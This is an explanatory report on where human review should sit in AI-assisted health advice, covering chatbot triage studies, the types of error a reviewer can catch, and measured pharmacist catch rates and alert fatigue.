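# Where human expert checkpoints should sit in AI-assisted health advice

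## What AI health advice is and what a human checkpoint does

AI health advice is guidance that a computer system produces about a particular person's symptoms, medicines or need for care. Most people get it from a chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. A user can describe a rash, or enter a blood result or the names of two medicines, and get an answer within seconds. A human checkpoint is a point at which a qualified person must or may review the advice, and can change or stop it.

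Medicine had human checkpoints before chatbots existed. A pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription before handing over the medicine. A triage nurse sorts patients by urgency, often by telephone, and decides who needs an ambulance and who can wait. Specialists at poison centres tell callers whether a suspected poisoning needs treatment. These people act as gatekeepers, because a patient needs their agreement to get a medicine, a referral or an instruction. AI advice can now reach a patient without any of them reviewing it.

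### Chatbots, signed drafts and systems that act

The most familiar form of AI health advice is a public chatbot whose answers nobody reviews. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a health service to US users that can draw on their medical records and fitness data if they allow it. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), hundreds of physicians help to write test scenarios and scoring guides, and physicians tried the service before release. This work tests the model in general, but no clinician reads the answer that a particular user gets. OpenAI asks people to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. The checking therefore falls to the user. Liu, in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (2026), pointed out that people without clinical expertise frequently cannot scrutinise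 such answers, and put the number of Americans with limited health literacy at about 80 million.

Some AI health advice is a draft that a clinician signs. The AI writes, for example, a reply to a patient's message, and a doctor or nurse reads it, edits it and sends it under their own name. OpenAI's *Keeping patients first* cites an American Medical Association finding that more than four in five US physicians used AI for at least one purpose in 2026, more than double the 2023 rate. That figure covers every use, including paperwork, so the share who sign AI-written advice could be much lower.

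Other systems take actions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a chatbot in Utah, made by the company Doctronic, that confirms a patient has a valid prescription, asks about medical history, and either renews the prescription and sends it to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. In July 2026 doctors still reviewed every order, so the system was in effect producing signed drafts. The company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Removing the doctor's signature would put the same software in a different category. Systems that act will probably do more than renew prescriptions. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, announced in November 2026, includes "computer-use agents", AI that operates other programs, for work across healthcare software.

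### How many people use it

OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. The figure was 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Many of these questions are low-stakes, such as how to prepare for an appointment or plan a healthier routine, so the total is a poor measure of how often a wrong answer could hurt someone.

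Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Other surveys ask the question differently and get somewhat lower totals. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) found that one in four adults, or more than 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, counted only people who do so at least monthly and found 29% in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

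The 15% of US adults who use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor deserve the most attention, because a wrong answer can mean that no professional ever sees the patient. If a quarter of US adults is 66 million people, 15% is about 40 million. The 15% figure seems reliable, since KFF (2026) found 16% in a separate poll of 1,343 adults a few months earlier.

That earlier poll also shows how often people arrange their own checks. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Young adults followed up less often. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had used it without following up, which is more than half of the young users. Some of them may not have needed a doctor. Even a follow-up visit is a limited check, because the doctor hears only what the patient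 remembers of the advice, perhaps days after the patient acted on it.

### Four features of a checkpoint

An invented case helps show what a proper checkpoint would need. Late one evening, a parent tells an AI health service that their toddler has swallowed two tablets, and asks whether she needs to go to hospital. The right answer depends on which medicine it was, how strong the tablets were, how much she weighs and how long ago she swallowed them. Depending on the medicine, two tablets may be an emergency or may only require keeping an eye on her. The AI tells the parent to keep her at home and watch for drowsiness.

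How much a reviewer can catch depends largely on what they see. A nurse who sees only the AI's reply can judge little beyond whether it sounds sensible. If she sees the whole conversation, she may notice that the AI never asked for the name of the medicine. She can't learn facts the parent never typed unless she can ask for them.

It matters whether the nurse sees the answer before or after the parent does, and whether she sees it before or after making up her own mind about the case. A check is independent if the reviewer reaches a judgement before seeing the answer. This is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Liu applied the term to patients who take a fluent chatbot's suggestions for medical certainties, but a tired nurse with a plausible draft on the screen can make the same mistake.

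The reviewer also needs to be able to change the outcome, for example by rewriting the answer, blocking it or phoning the parent. If she can only file a comment that nobody has to act on, the service has no checkpoint.

The last feature is what happens if the reviewer does nothing, perhaps because she is on another call or the queue is too long. Either the answer goes out after a set time or it waits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase of the Doctronic pilot, so a renewal waits until the doctor acts. Waiting is a safe default for a patient with a fortnight's tablets left, but a poor one for the toddler, whose parent will have to decide alone without an answer.

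A checkpoint can have all four features on paper and still be a rubber stamp that approves nearly everything, including the errors it should catch.

### The same question at four positions

A service could put its reviewer in any of four places, and the features change with the place.

| Position | What the reviewer sees | When | Power | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | The parent's question and the AI's draft | Before the parent has an answer | Rewrite or block the draft | The parent waits |
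| Escalation | Only the cases that a rule or the AI marks | Before the parent has an answer | Take over the case | Marked cases wait; the others have already gone out |
| Later gatekeeper | What the parent says or asks for | After the answer, before the next step | Refuse, question or redirect | The next step does not happen |
| Sampling audit | A selected share of past conversations | After the parent has the advice, often much later | Contact the family; have the system changed | The advice stands |

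With review before release, a nurse reads the parent's message and the AI's draft, notices that the medicine's name is missing and asks for it. This arrangement gives the toddler the best chance of a timely correction of the four, provided a nurse is available. It is also the most expensive, because a nurse has to read every parent's question.

Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a person because a rule or the AI itself marks it as risky or uncertain. A service might escalate every message that mentions a child and a swallowed medicine. For Legion, another prescription service in Utah, the Utah Department of Commerce lists the triggers as suicidality, severe adverse effects, indications of mania, pregnancy and a request for a human. Reviewers can then spend their time on the cases that seem to need it. But this protects the toddler only if her case is marked. If her parent writes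 that she "got into grandma's handbag" and mentions the tablets only in passing, the rule may not trigger, and then no toxicologist, however skilled, will see the message.

A later gatekeeper is someone the patient has to pass anyway. Suppose the AI also suggests buying something at the pharmacy to settle the child's stomach. The pharmacist asks who it is for, hears about the two tablets and tells the parent to ring a poison centre at once. This check costs the AI service nothing, but it happens only because the advice sent the parent to a shop. If the AI had said only to keep the child at home, no pharmacist would have been involved. Similarly, a triage nurse at the hospital never sees the children the AI kept at home.

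In a sampling audit, someone reviews a selected share of cases after the advice has gone out. If the auditor reads one conversation in fifty, chosen at random, there is a 2% chance that this toddler's is among them, and by then it may be too late to help her. But an audit can find repeated errors. If the AI regularly fails to ask which medicine a child has swallowed, reading twenty conversations out of a thousand will probably reveal it, and correcting the error protects other children later.

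### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose 1,000 parents ask this kind of question in a year and the AI gets 50 of them wrong (these numbers are also invented). In 30 of the 50, it advises keeping a child at home who needs hospital care. This is under-triage, judging a case less urgent than it is. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies. In the other 20 cases, the AI sends a child to hospital who would have been fine at home. This is over-triage, judging a case more urgent than it is.

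A nurse reviews all 1,000 answers before release. She corrects 24 of the 30 under-triaged cases and 8 of the 20 over-triaged ones. Her catch rate, the share of erroneous items reaching the checkpoint that she stops or corrects, is 32 out of 50, or 64%. For the under-triaged cases alone, which are the dangerous errors, it is 80%. She also sends 19 families to hospital when the AI was right to keep the child at home. These are false alarms, correct items that the reviewer wrongly stops or changes, and they make up 2% of the 950 correct answers.

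The nurse reduces the number of children who stay at home in danger from 30 to 6. Needless hospital trips rise from 20 to 31, because she cancels 8 and adds 19. Most parents would accept that trade-off, but a catch rate alone would not show it. A nurse who sent every child to hospital would catch all 30 dangerous errors, while raising a false alarm for every child whom the AI had rightly kept at home.

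The catch rate also leaves out mistakes that never reach the reviewer. Under escalation, a nurse could correct every mistake sent to her while most of the AI's mistakes went straight to parents. The catch rate also can't be counted directly in real work, because nobody has the list of 50 wrong answers. To measure it, a supervisor can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real or simulated cases.

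### What the check costs

If the nurse spends three minutes on each question, she spends 50 hours a year reviewing, or about two hours for each dangerous error she stops. That is little time if the tablets can kill, but a lot if the worst outcome is a bad night. The review also makes parents wait, including those the AI had correctly told to leave for hospital immediately, so a slow check can injure a child whom the unchecked answer would have helped.

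Price and delay can also shut people out. In KFF's earlier poll, 19% of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for doing so, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. If review means paying for an answer and waiting until morning for it, some of these people will go without, so the fair comparison for them is between an unchecked answer and no answer. A checkpoint therefore has to prevent enough harm to justify the reviewer's time, the false alarms, the delay and the loss of access for some people. Whether it does depends on how often the AI is wrong, how serious its errors are, and how many of them the reviewer would notice.

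## Where AI health advice goes wrong, and which errors a reviewer could see

Some errors in AI health advice are in the answer itself, where a reviewer can read them. Others arise in the exchange between the chatbot and the patient, and the answer can still look sound. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published one large study of each kind of error.

### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool within days of its first release to a limited group in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results, making 60 short written cases. The team ran each case under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as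 lack of transport, and whether the prompt included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Each of the 960 prompts told the chatbot to pick one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set the correct levels from clinical guidelines.

Half the vignettes had a single correct triage level. On these, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right for 93% of the cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days, but for only 48% of emergencies and 35% of non-urgent cases. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it under-triaged the case to the 24-to-48-hour level. In 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, it over-triaged, mostly by recommending a scheduled appointment and never by sending the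 patient to an emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from only four vignettes about two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate run of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot under-triaged nobody. It seems weaker at recognizing emergencies that build up gradually, and the 52% figure is a poor guide to emergencies in general.

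The asthma answers help show what a reviewer could catch, because the chatbot gave its reasons. One explanation listed raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it. A clinician reading that explanation could have seen the warning sign. The chatbot also gave the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason for waiting.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the effect of remarks from a friend or relative, most of which played the symptoms down, though some were falsely alarming. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The effect is statistically solid, but 30 of the 32 changes that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and only 21 of the 40 changes overall were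 towards less urgent care. The remarks had no significant effect on cases with one correct answer.

An automatic safeguard in ChatGPT Health, a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, did worse. For a 27-year-old patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner. Escalation depends on triggers like this one, so a reviewer who waited for the banner would have missed most of these patients.

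### OpenAI's reply and the tests on later models

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test did rule those out, since the prompt required a triage level even where the chatbot would normally have asked a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that performance is unlikely to be better in real use, because patients give less complete information than a clinician's vignette contains.

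*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

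Most of that swing comes from how the scorers treated hedged answers. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the typical free-text answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The scorers, two AI models instructed to grade only the main recommendation, put this in the 24-to-48-hour category. All the free-text misses were of this kind. A physician who audited a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

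So 52% is not a usable error rate for current chatbots. Even ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies when the vignettes carried no added remarks or obstacles. But the retest doesn't show that the models are reliable either. With the original prompt, the six models placed 82% of all vignettes at an acceptable triage level, barely more than ChatGPT Health's 80%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models, not the health product, and relied on one physician for the audit. They also dropped a claim from an earlier version of the paper, based on 17 cases written for the purpose, that natural conversation corrects triage errors. On the original vignettes, natural wording with free answers lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

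Other 2026 tests found the same kind of mistake at lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on breathing problems and found under-triage in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses to high-risk cases, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's, with 50 responses from each. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 16%. Here too, the chatbots' explanations often described a severe deterioration and then justified waiting a day or two, for instance because the patient had no active suicidal intent.

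OpenAI's own results are more favourable. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model available to free users, with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. They judged that the model missed red flags less often. OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the comparison, so it deserves less weight than the outside tests, but its result is consistent with the general trend. On difficult written cases, the later models in the outside tests under-triaged between about one in twenty and one in five emergencies. Telephone nurses also under-triage, so these rates alone do not show that a human reviewer would reduce the errors.

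If a model reported lower confidence when it was wrong, a service could send its low-confidence cases to a person. *ELICITED* (2026), a test in which models ask questions before judging urgency, examined the worst errors, where a model put a patient from the top two of five urgency levels into the bottom two. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence in those cases, but not every model did. A service would therefore have to test its own model before relying on reported confidence to trigger a human check.

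### The Oxford trial

Ramaswamy and colleagues had no one play the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave that role to 1,298 adults in the UK, using everyday medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

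When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models were good at naming conditions but not at triage, so the poor results can't be attributed only to their users.

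The transcripts show that relevant conditions were lost more often after the model had mentioned them than before. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So of every 100 cases, the models could identify a relevant condition in about 95 when they had all the facts and mentioned one in about 69 when a person supplied the facts, but the person's final answer included one in fewer than 35.

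Bean and colleagues then read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. The model also made plain errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

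The trial has two obvious weaknesses. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real crushing headache may describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions. That doesn't show that their users would make better decisions, and tests with simulated patients may not settle the question. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by AI, these named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people had.

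### Medicines and a documented poisoning

Both of these studies are about how urgently someone needs care. Advice about medicines has been tested less, and Mount Sinai, where Ramaswamy's team works, lists medication safety among the subjects it wants to study next. The most relevant evidence is about the questions models ask before giving advice. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models through whole consultations, found that they most often failed to ask about past medical history. DeepSeek-V3 omitted it in 95% of cases, MedGemma in 69% and HuatuoGPT-o1 in 62%. The models also frequently failed to ask about allergies. A common painkiller can be the right recommendation for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease or a previous reaction, and a model can't identify that person without asking.

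The best-known injury linked to AI health advice is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by doctors at the University of Washington, describes a 60-year-old man who worried about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, then spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide, a former sedative that now has uses such as cleaning. He bought it online. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him.

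The doctors could not verify what ChatGPT had told the man, so nobody can say which mistake caused the poisoning. The chatbot may have recommended bromide as a food, which would be wrong. It may have named bromide as a chemical substitute for chloride without asking what he wanted it for. Or it may have explained that the substitution was for cleaning, and he mistook this for dietary advice. A reviewer reading the conversation could have quickly told which of these had happened. But nobody screened his purchase of the bromide, and doctors learned of the case only when he was already very ill.

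Court cases may eventually supply more examples. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* mentions a pastor in Florida who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. Publicised cases can't show how often such harm occurs, because people who stay at home on bad advice and recover have no reason to report it, and those who die may leave no record of having asked.

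### Four types of error

The three possible explanations of the bromide case correspond to three types of error: wrong content, a question the chatbot never asked, and correct advice that the user misunderstood or ignored. The Oxford transcripts show a fourth type, in which the user left out facts. Neither Ramaswamy's team nor Bean's put a professional between the chatbot and the user, so the entries below are inferences from what each reviewer would see.

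| Error | Reads only the final answer | Reads the whole conversation | Speaks to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Yes, if it would be wrong for anyone; otherwise only if the answer repeats the key facts | Usually | Usually, and she can check the facts |
| A question never asked | Rarely | Yes, if she looks for what is missing | Yes, and she can get the answer |
| Facts the user left out | No | Sometimes she can suspect a gap | Often, if she asks and the patient knows |
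| Correct advice misunderstood or ignored | No | Only if a later message shows it | Misunderstanding, yes; whether the patient acts on it, only by a later call |

Wrong content is the easiest error to catch, but how easy depends on the advice. Anyone with medical training would stop an answer that recommended sodium bromide as a seasoning. But "See a doctor within 48 hours" is sensible for thousands of complaints and dangerous for a worsening asthma attack, so the reviewer needs to know the symptoms, which a short answer may not repeat. The reviewer also needs medical training. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. The panel was small, but its ratings are a reason to doubt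 that patients can check the advice themselves. Physicians miss errors too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) documents doctors accepting wrong model answers.

Reviewers may also disagree about what is wrong. In the audit by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the physician reviewed 15 contested answers a second time. The level of care the physician thought appropriate was within the original study's accepted range for only six. If a service measured that physician's catch rate against the original answer key, it would count some reasonable judgements as false alarms or misses.

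As with the toddler's unnamed tablets, a reviewer can't see from the final answer that the model failed to ask a question. Even with the whole conversation, she needs her own list of what should be there. The models also differ most in whether they ask questions. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Flash asked the patient something 52% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 17%. A service could therefore reduce these errors by choosing a different model or changing its instructions, before paying anyone to look for them.

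When the user leaves something out, it is hard to say whether the mistake is the chatbot's or the user's. A parent may forget to mention that a child has asthma, but a good interviewer would have asked, and a reviewer could see from the transcript that the chatbot didn't. Other omissions are harder to spot because the user seems to have given a full answer. A patient who types "no other medicines" may not count herbal tablets, and one of Bean's participants appeared to hold information back on purpose to test the model. Only a conversation with the patient is likely to reveal these omissions, and even that fails if the patient doesn't know the missing information.

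Access to medical records might fill some of the gaps, although OpenAI warns that a record connected to ChatGPT may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. Adding test results and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy on the cases with one correct answer from 55% to 78%, and cut over-triage of the non-urgent ones from 95% to 34%. The added information didn't help with the emergencies, where under-triage was slightly higher, though that difference could be chance.

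The last type of error is the hardest for a reviewer to see, because the answer is right. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions that users listed at the end were correct 39% of the time, little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. A reviewer cannot watch users choose, but if she sees the answer before release, she can make a wrong choice less likely by deleting the weak suggestions and putting the instruction first. Conditional advice needs particular care. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is correct but useless to someone who cannot measure them. A nurse on the telephone can ask whether the patient has a meter.

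Even patients who understand advice to seek emergency care may not follow it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes one study in which 53% of the people an AI tool triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere, and others may have been right to stay at home because the tool had over-triaged them. An auditor who read only the transcripts could not tell these people from those who were in danger and did nothing. The auditor would find correct advice and mark every case as a success.

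## Pharmacists: what the prescription check catches and misses

A pharmacist can refuse to supply a prescription medicine, whether a doctor wrote the prescription or an AI renewed it, as Doctronic's chatbot does in Utah. People normally have to get these medicines from a pharmacy, so the pharmacist is a later check on much AI advice about medicines. Researchers and journalists have measured parts of this check, and their results give some idea of what a human checkpoint achieves when it is part of someone's routine work.

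### The four steps of the check

Suppose a patient takes simvastatin for high cholesterol, and a second doctor, who doesn't know this, prescribes clarithromycin, a common antibiotic. Each drug is relatively safe alone, but together they can break down muscle tissue and cause fatal kidney failure.

The pharmacist first checks that the prescribed dose is reasonable and that the new drug doesn't duplicate something the patient already takes. Software compares the drug with the patient's record and raises an alert if two medicines interact. The pharmacist can dismiss the alert, warn the patient or ring the doctor. After a colleague or a robot fills the bottle, the pharmacist compares the pills with the prescription, a step called product verification. Finally, the pharmacist counsels the patient on how to take the medicine and what to avoid. If the patient buys simvastatin somewhere else, the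 pharmacist may learn of it only during counselling.

Product verification is meant to stop dispensing errors, which are the pharmacy's own mistakes, such as supplying 10 mg tablets instead of 5 mg ones. The other steps mainly stop errors by the prescriber. El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues (2025) kept the two kinds of error separate in their review of 73 studies, *Medication errors in community pharmacies*. Anyone who uses pharmacy figures to judge a check on AI advice should do the same. A dispensing error rate measures how accurately a pharmacy carries out instructions, whether or not those instructions are right. The better comparison for AI advice is the share of prescribers' errors that pharmacists stop.

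### How often pharmacies make errors

The usual figure for dispensing errors, 1.6%, comes from *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (Um, Clough and Tan, 2024), which pooled 62 studies, 44 of them from hospitals. Individual results ranged from 0 to 33.3%. I², which estimates how much of the spread between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 100%. Because the 1.6% averages such different results, no particular pharmacy should assume its own rate is close to it.

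One difference between the studies is the denominator. Of the 62 studies, 45 divided errors by items dispensed, seven by doses and five by patients. Suppose 100 patients each collect five medicines in packs of 28 tablets, and eight patients each get one wrong tablet. The pharmacy's error rate is 8% of patients, 1.6% of items or 0.06% of doses.

How errors are found probably matters even more. Talay and Vickers (2024), in *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service*, counted the errors that patients reported to an Australian online provider that employs one of the two researchers. *The road to safer dispensing* counts errors that staff recorded in a hospital dispensary. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* counts reports made under Sweden's mandatory system, while Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues (2024),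 in *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, used voluntary reports. Gao, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services*, describe a Chinese hospital's online pharmacy that found its errors through a daily stock count. All five rates below are per item, order or prescription.

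| Source | How the errors came to light | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Talay and Vickers | Patients reported them | 0.35% |
| *The road to safer dispensing* | Dispensary staff recorded them | 0.27% |
| *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* | Mandatory reports, December 2007 | 0.015% |
| Mäkinen and colleagues | Voluntary reports, 2020 | 0.003% |
| Gao and colleagues | Daily stock count | 0.0008% |

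The Finnish rate is 2,117 reports divided by 67.1 million prescriptions, and no more than 68% of eligible pharmacies reported anything in any year. The Chinese rate is three errors in 373,936 prescriptions, 2,000 times lower than the pooled average. The pharmacists weren't necessarily that much more accurate, because a stock count readily reveals a missing or surplus pack but is poor at revealing errors such as the wrong instructions on the right pack.

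The Finnish data are more useful for following change over time. Reports fell from 3,578 in 2018 to 2,117 in 2020, after pharmacies began scanning a code on every package in 2019. Their software compares the scanned package with the product that the pharmacist selected on screen. Reports of the wrong strength fell by about half, and reports of the wrong quantity or pack size fell from 517 to 115. But if the pharmacist selects the wrong product on screen, a package of that product will pass the scan.

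Over the six years, patients found half of the reported errors, pharmacy staff 30% and patients' relatives 7%. Patients can notice that a familiar tablet has changed colour, but few would recognise a dangerous interaction.

### How many prescriptions pharmacists question

At the Chinese online pharmacy, pharmacists reviewed 552,121 prescriptions over three years and did not approve 81,152 of them, or 14.7%. They then messaged the doctor, who either confirmed the prescription or wrote a new one. The count includes prescriptions that the doctor confirmed, so it shows how often pharmacists objected and can't serve as the doctors' error rate. Gao and colleagues report that 92.58% of prescriptions were appropriate, but they calculated the unapproved share by dividing by the number of medicines. Dividing by the number of prescriptions lowers the appropriate share to 85.3%.

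They report only six mistakes by the reviewers, a rate of 0.0011%, all found by pharmacists during a second check at dispensing. Five were problems the first reviewer had missed, including a 0.5 mg dose of an antiviral normally given at 300 mg, and one was a false alarm. Calculating a catch rate would also require a count of the errors that both checks missed.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports how many inappropriate prescriptions pharmacists caught and missed. Senior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital independently judged 213 past prescriptions and found 62 inappropriate, mostly because the drug did not fit the recorded diagnosis. Two junior pharmacists, working without AI, caught 34 of the 62 (55%) and raised false alarms on 9 of the 151 appropriate prescriptions.

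Two inexperienced reviewers at one hospital are a small sample, and a mismatch with the recorded diagnosis may sometimes be a harmless clerical slip. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a prescriber's error. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors* found error rates from 0 to 91% of medicines prescribed in outpatient care. El Hajj and colleagues count a missing patient age as an error, as well as a wrong strength. Still, a 55% catch rate measured against an independent answer key is more informative than the near-perfect record of a department that checked itself.

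The same two pharmacists also reviewed prescriptions with alerts from an AI model. The AI flagged 77 prescriptions, including all 62 inappropriate ones. The pharmacists caught 61 of the 62 with its help, and their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. They dismissed 10 of the AI's 15 false alarms and accepted five. When the senior pharmacists looked again, this time knowing the results, they decided that three of those five were real problems.

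These are good results, but the AI missed none of the 62, so the study could not show whether the pharmacists would notice an error that it had overlooked, which is the case that matters most for a check on AI. The pharmacists may have spent less time on prescriptions without an alert, and Liu and colleagues recommend periodic audits of those. Overreliance on software is a known problem in pharmacies. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, examined a Chinese hospital centre that prepares intravenous drugs. They wrote that reviewers missed bad prescriptions because they had too little time, the software was outdated and they depended on it too much. The centre then had pharmacists read the prescriptions that the software had approved, updated the software and restricted the hours in which doctors could submit prescriptions. It identified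 more improper prescriptions afterwards.

### Why people dismiss alerts

None of the 213 prescriptions in Shanghai contained a clinically significant drug interaction, so the study could not test the best-known weakness of the prescription check. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Those figures are for doctors, but pharmacists use similar software and also get "alert fatigue", the habit of ignoring warnings because there are so many.

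An override can be correct, because the doctor may already know about the interaction and be monitoring the patient. Many alerts are also false, which can happen even with accurate software if real problems are rare. The Shanghai AI flagged every inappropriate prescription and about 10% of the appropriate ones. Because 29% of the prescriptions in that sample were inappropriate, 80% of its alerts were correct. If only 50 of 1,000 prescriptions were inappropriate, it would flag those 50 and about 94 others, so 35% of its alerts would be correct. If only 10 were inappropriate, that share would fall to 9%. A pharmacist who dismissed every alert would then be right more than nine times out of ten, and would have little warning when an alert was correct. A service that escalates risky chatbot conversations to a nurse could have the same problem.

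### The Chicago Tribune test

The clearest measurement of the whole prescription check is the Chicago Tribune's test of 255 pharmacies, most of them in the Chicago area, reported in *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (Roe, Long and King, 2016). Two pharmacy professors helped choose five pairs of drugs with well-established interactions. Three pairs were life-threatening, one could make the patient pass out, and one could make a contraceptive fail. A Chicago doctor wrote the prescriptions. According to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used 'rock-solid science' to shake up pharmacies* (2017), 15 reporters took them to the pharmacies under their real names, without saying they were journalists.

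A pharmacy passed if the pharmacist warned the reporter or tried to contact the doctor. A leaflet in the bag did not count. The drug pairs were in effect seeded errors, and 48% of the pharmacies caught them, while the other 52% sold the drugs without a warning. One CVS store sold a reporter the clarithromycin and simvastatin from the example above within minutes.

Walgreens, the best chain, failed 30% of the time, and CVS, the worst, failed 63% of the time. MedCity News' *How is this still a thing?* reports a 72% failure rate for independent pharmacies. The reporters visited only about 30 stores per chain, so the ranking of the chains between Walgreens and CVS means little.

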